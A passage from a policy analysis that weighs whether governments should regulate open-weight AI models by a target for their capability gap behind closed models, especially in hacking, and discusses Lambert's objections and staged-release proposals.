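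The main weakness of a target for the gap is that misuse depends on what open models can do, regardless of how far ahead closed models are. AISI's trends report finds that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles about every eight months. If open models improve at that rate and stay six months behind, the government will keep meeting a six-month target, but after two years open models will be able to complete tasks about eight times as long as at the start.

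Something similar happened with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which were released about a month apart. In the tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 got about 50% farther through the simulated network than GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the leading closed models.

A fixed target in months also lets the gap in ability grow whenever closed models improve faster, as they did in autumn 2026. The government could set the target in points instead, but it would still be comparing open models with closed models that keep improving.

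Officials could also reach the target by doing something harmful or useless. When the US government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, the best closed model still on general sale was a weaker one, so the released gap narrowed even though no open model had improved. A government could narrow the gap by keeping closed models off the market, or widen it by pressing closed developers to release powerful models early, which would put the public at more risk.

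A target would also give companies a number to lobby over. Closed developers benefit from a wide gap because it makes open models less attractive to their customers. Open developers have an incentive to tell customers that the gap is small and regulators that it is large. Lambert expects any limit on open models to rise more slowly than the limit on closed ones, partly because closed models are easier to secure and partly because their developers lobby more effectively. He also cites a report that Reflection, an open developer, asked US officials in June to exempt open models below a certain capability level.

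### Lambert's objections to judging open models by the gap

In his April article, Lambert objects that critics of open weights treat the gap as static and judge open models in general by one specific danger.

The gap in hacking has been fairly steady since July, but it was several months longer in 2025. Even with a steady gap, a fixed ceiling causes problems because open models keep improving. In July, Lambert feared that the US would ban or indefinitely delay open models clearly stronger than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. He expected open developers to pass that level within six months. By December, a ceiling at the level of GPT-5.5 would have blocked the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro and the leading American open model, Ergo. Both match newer and stronger closed models on Raschka's index.

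A fixed ceiling can still make sense for a specific danger if defenders remain as exposed as they were when the government set it. The government should raise or remove the ceiling when defences improve, regardless of how the gap has changed. For hacking, it could check how many hospitals and utilities have installed the relevant updates.

Lambert's objection to judging all open models by one danger is strongest against general bans. For example, a limit based on a general index would have blocked Kimi K3 over exploit-building skills it largely lacked. The objection is weaker against a rule based on hacking tests, although such a rule would also delay access to a model's ordinary programming skills, which come in the same file.

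Lambert accepts that hacking might become a "red line" beyond which releasing weights is hard to defend. He asks researchers to measure whether open models are keeping up at hacking and how much private access to Mythos Preview has helped defenders. If open models are keeping up and defenders are not, he would consider monitoring, and if necessary regulating, specific capabilities. Özcan and colleagues' proposal is compatible with this, since their staged releases depend on what developers can show about a model's safety, not on its distance from the frontier. Both approaches need official test results for each skill, but neither needs the government to choose how far behind open models should be.
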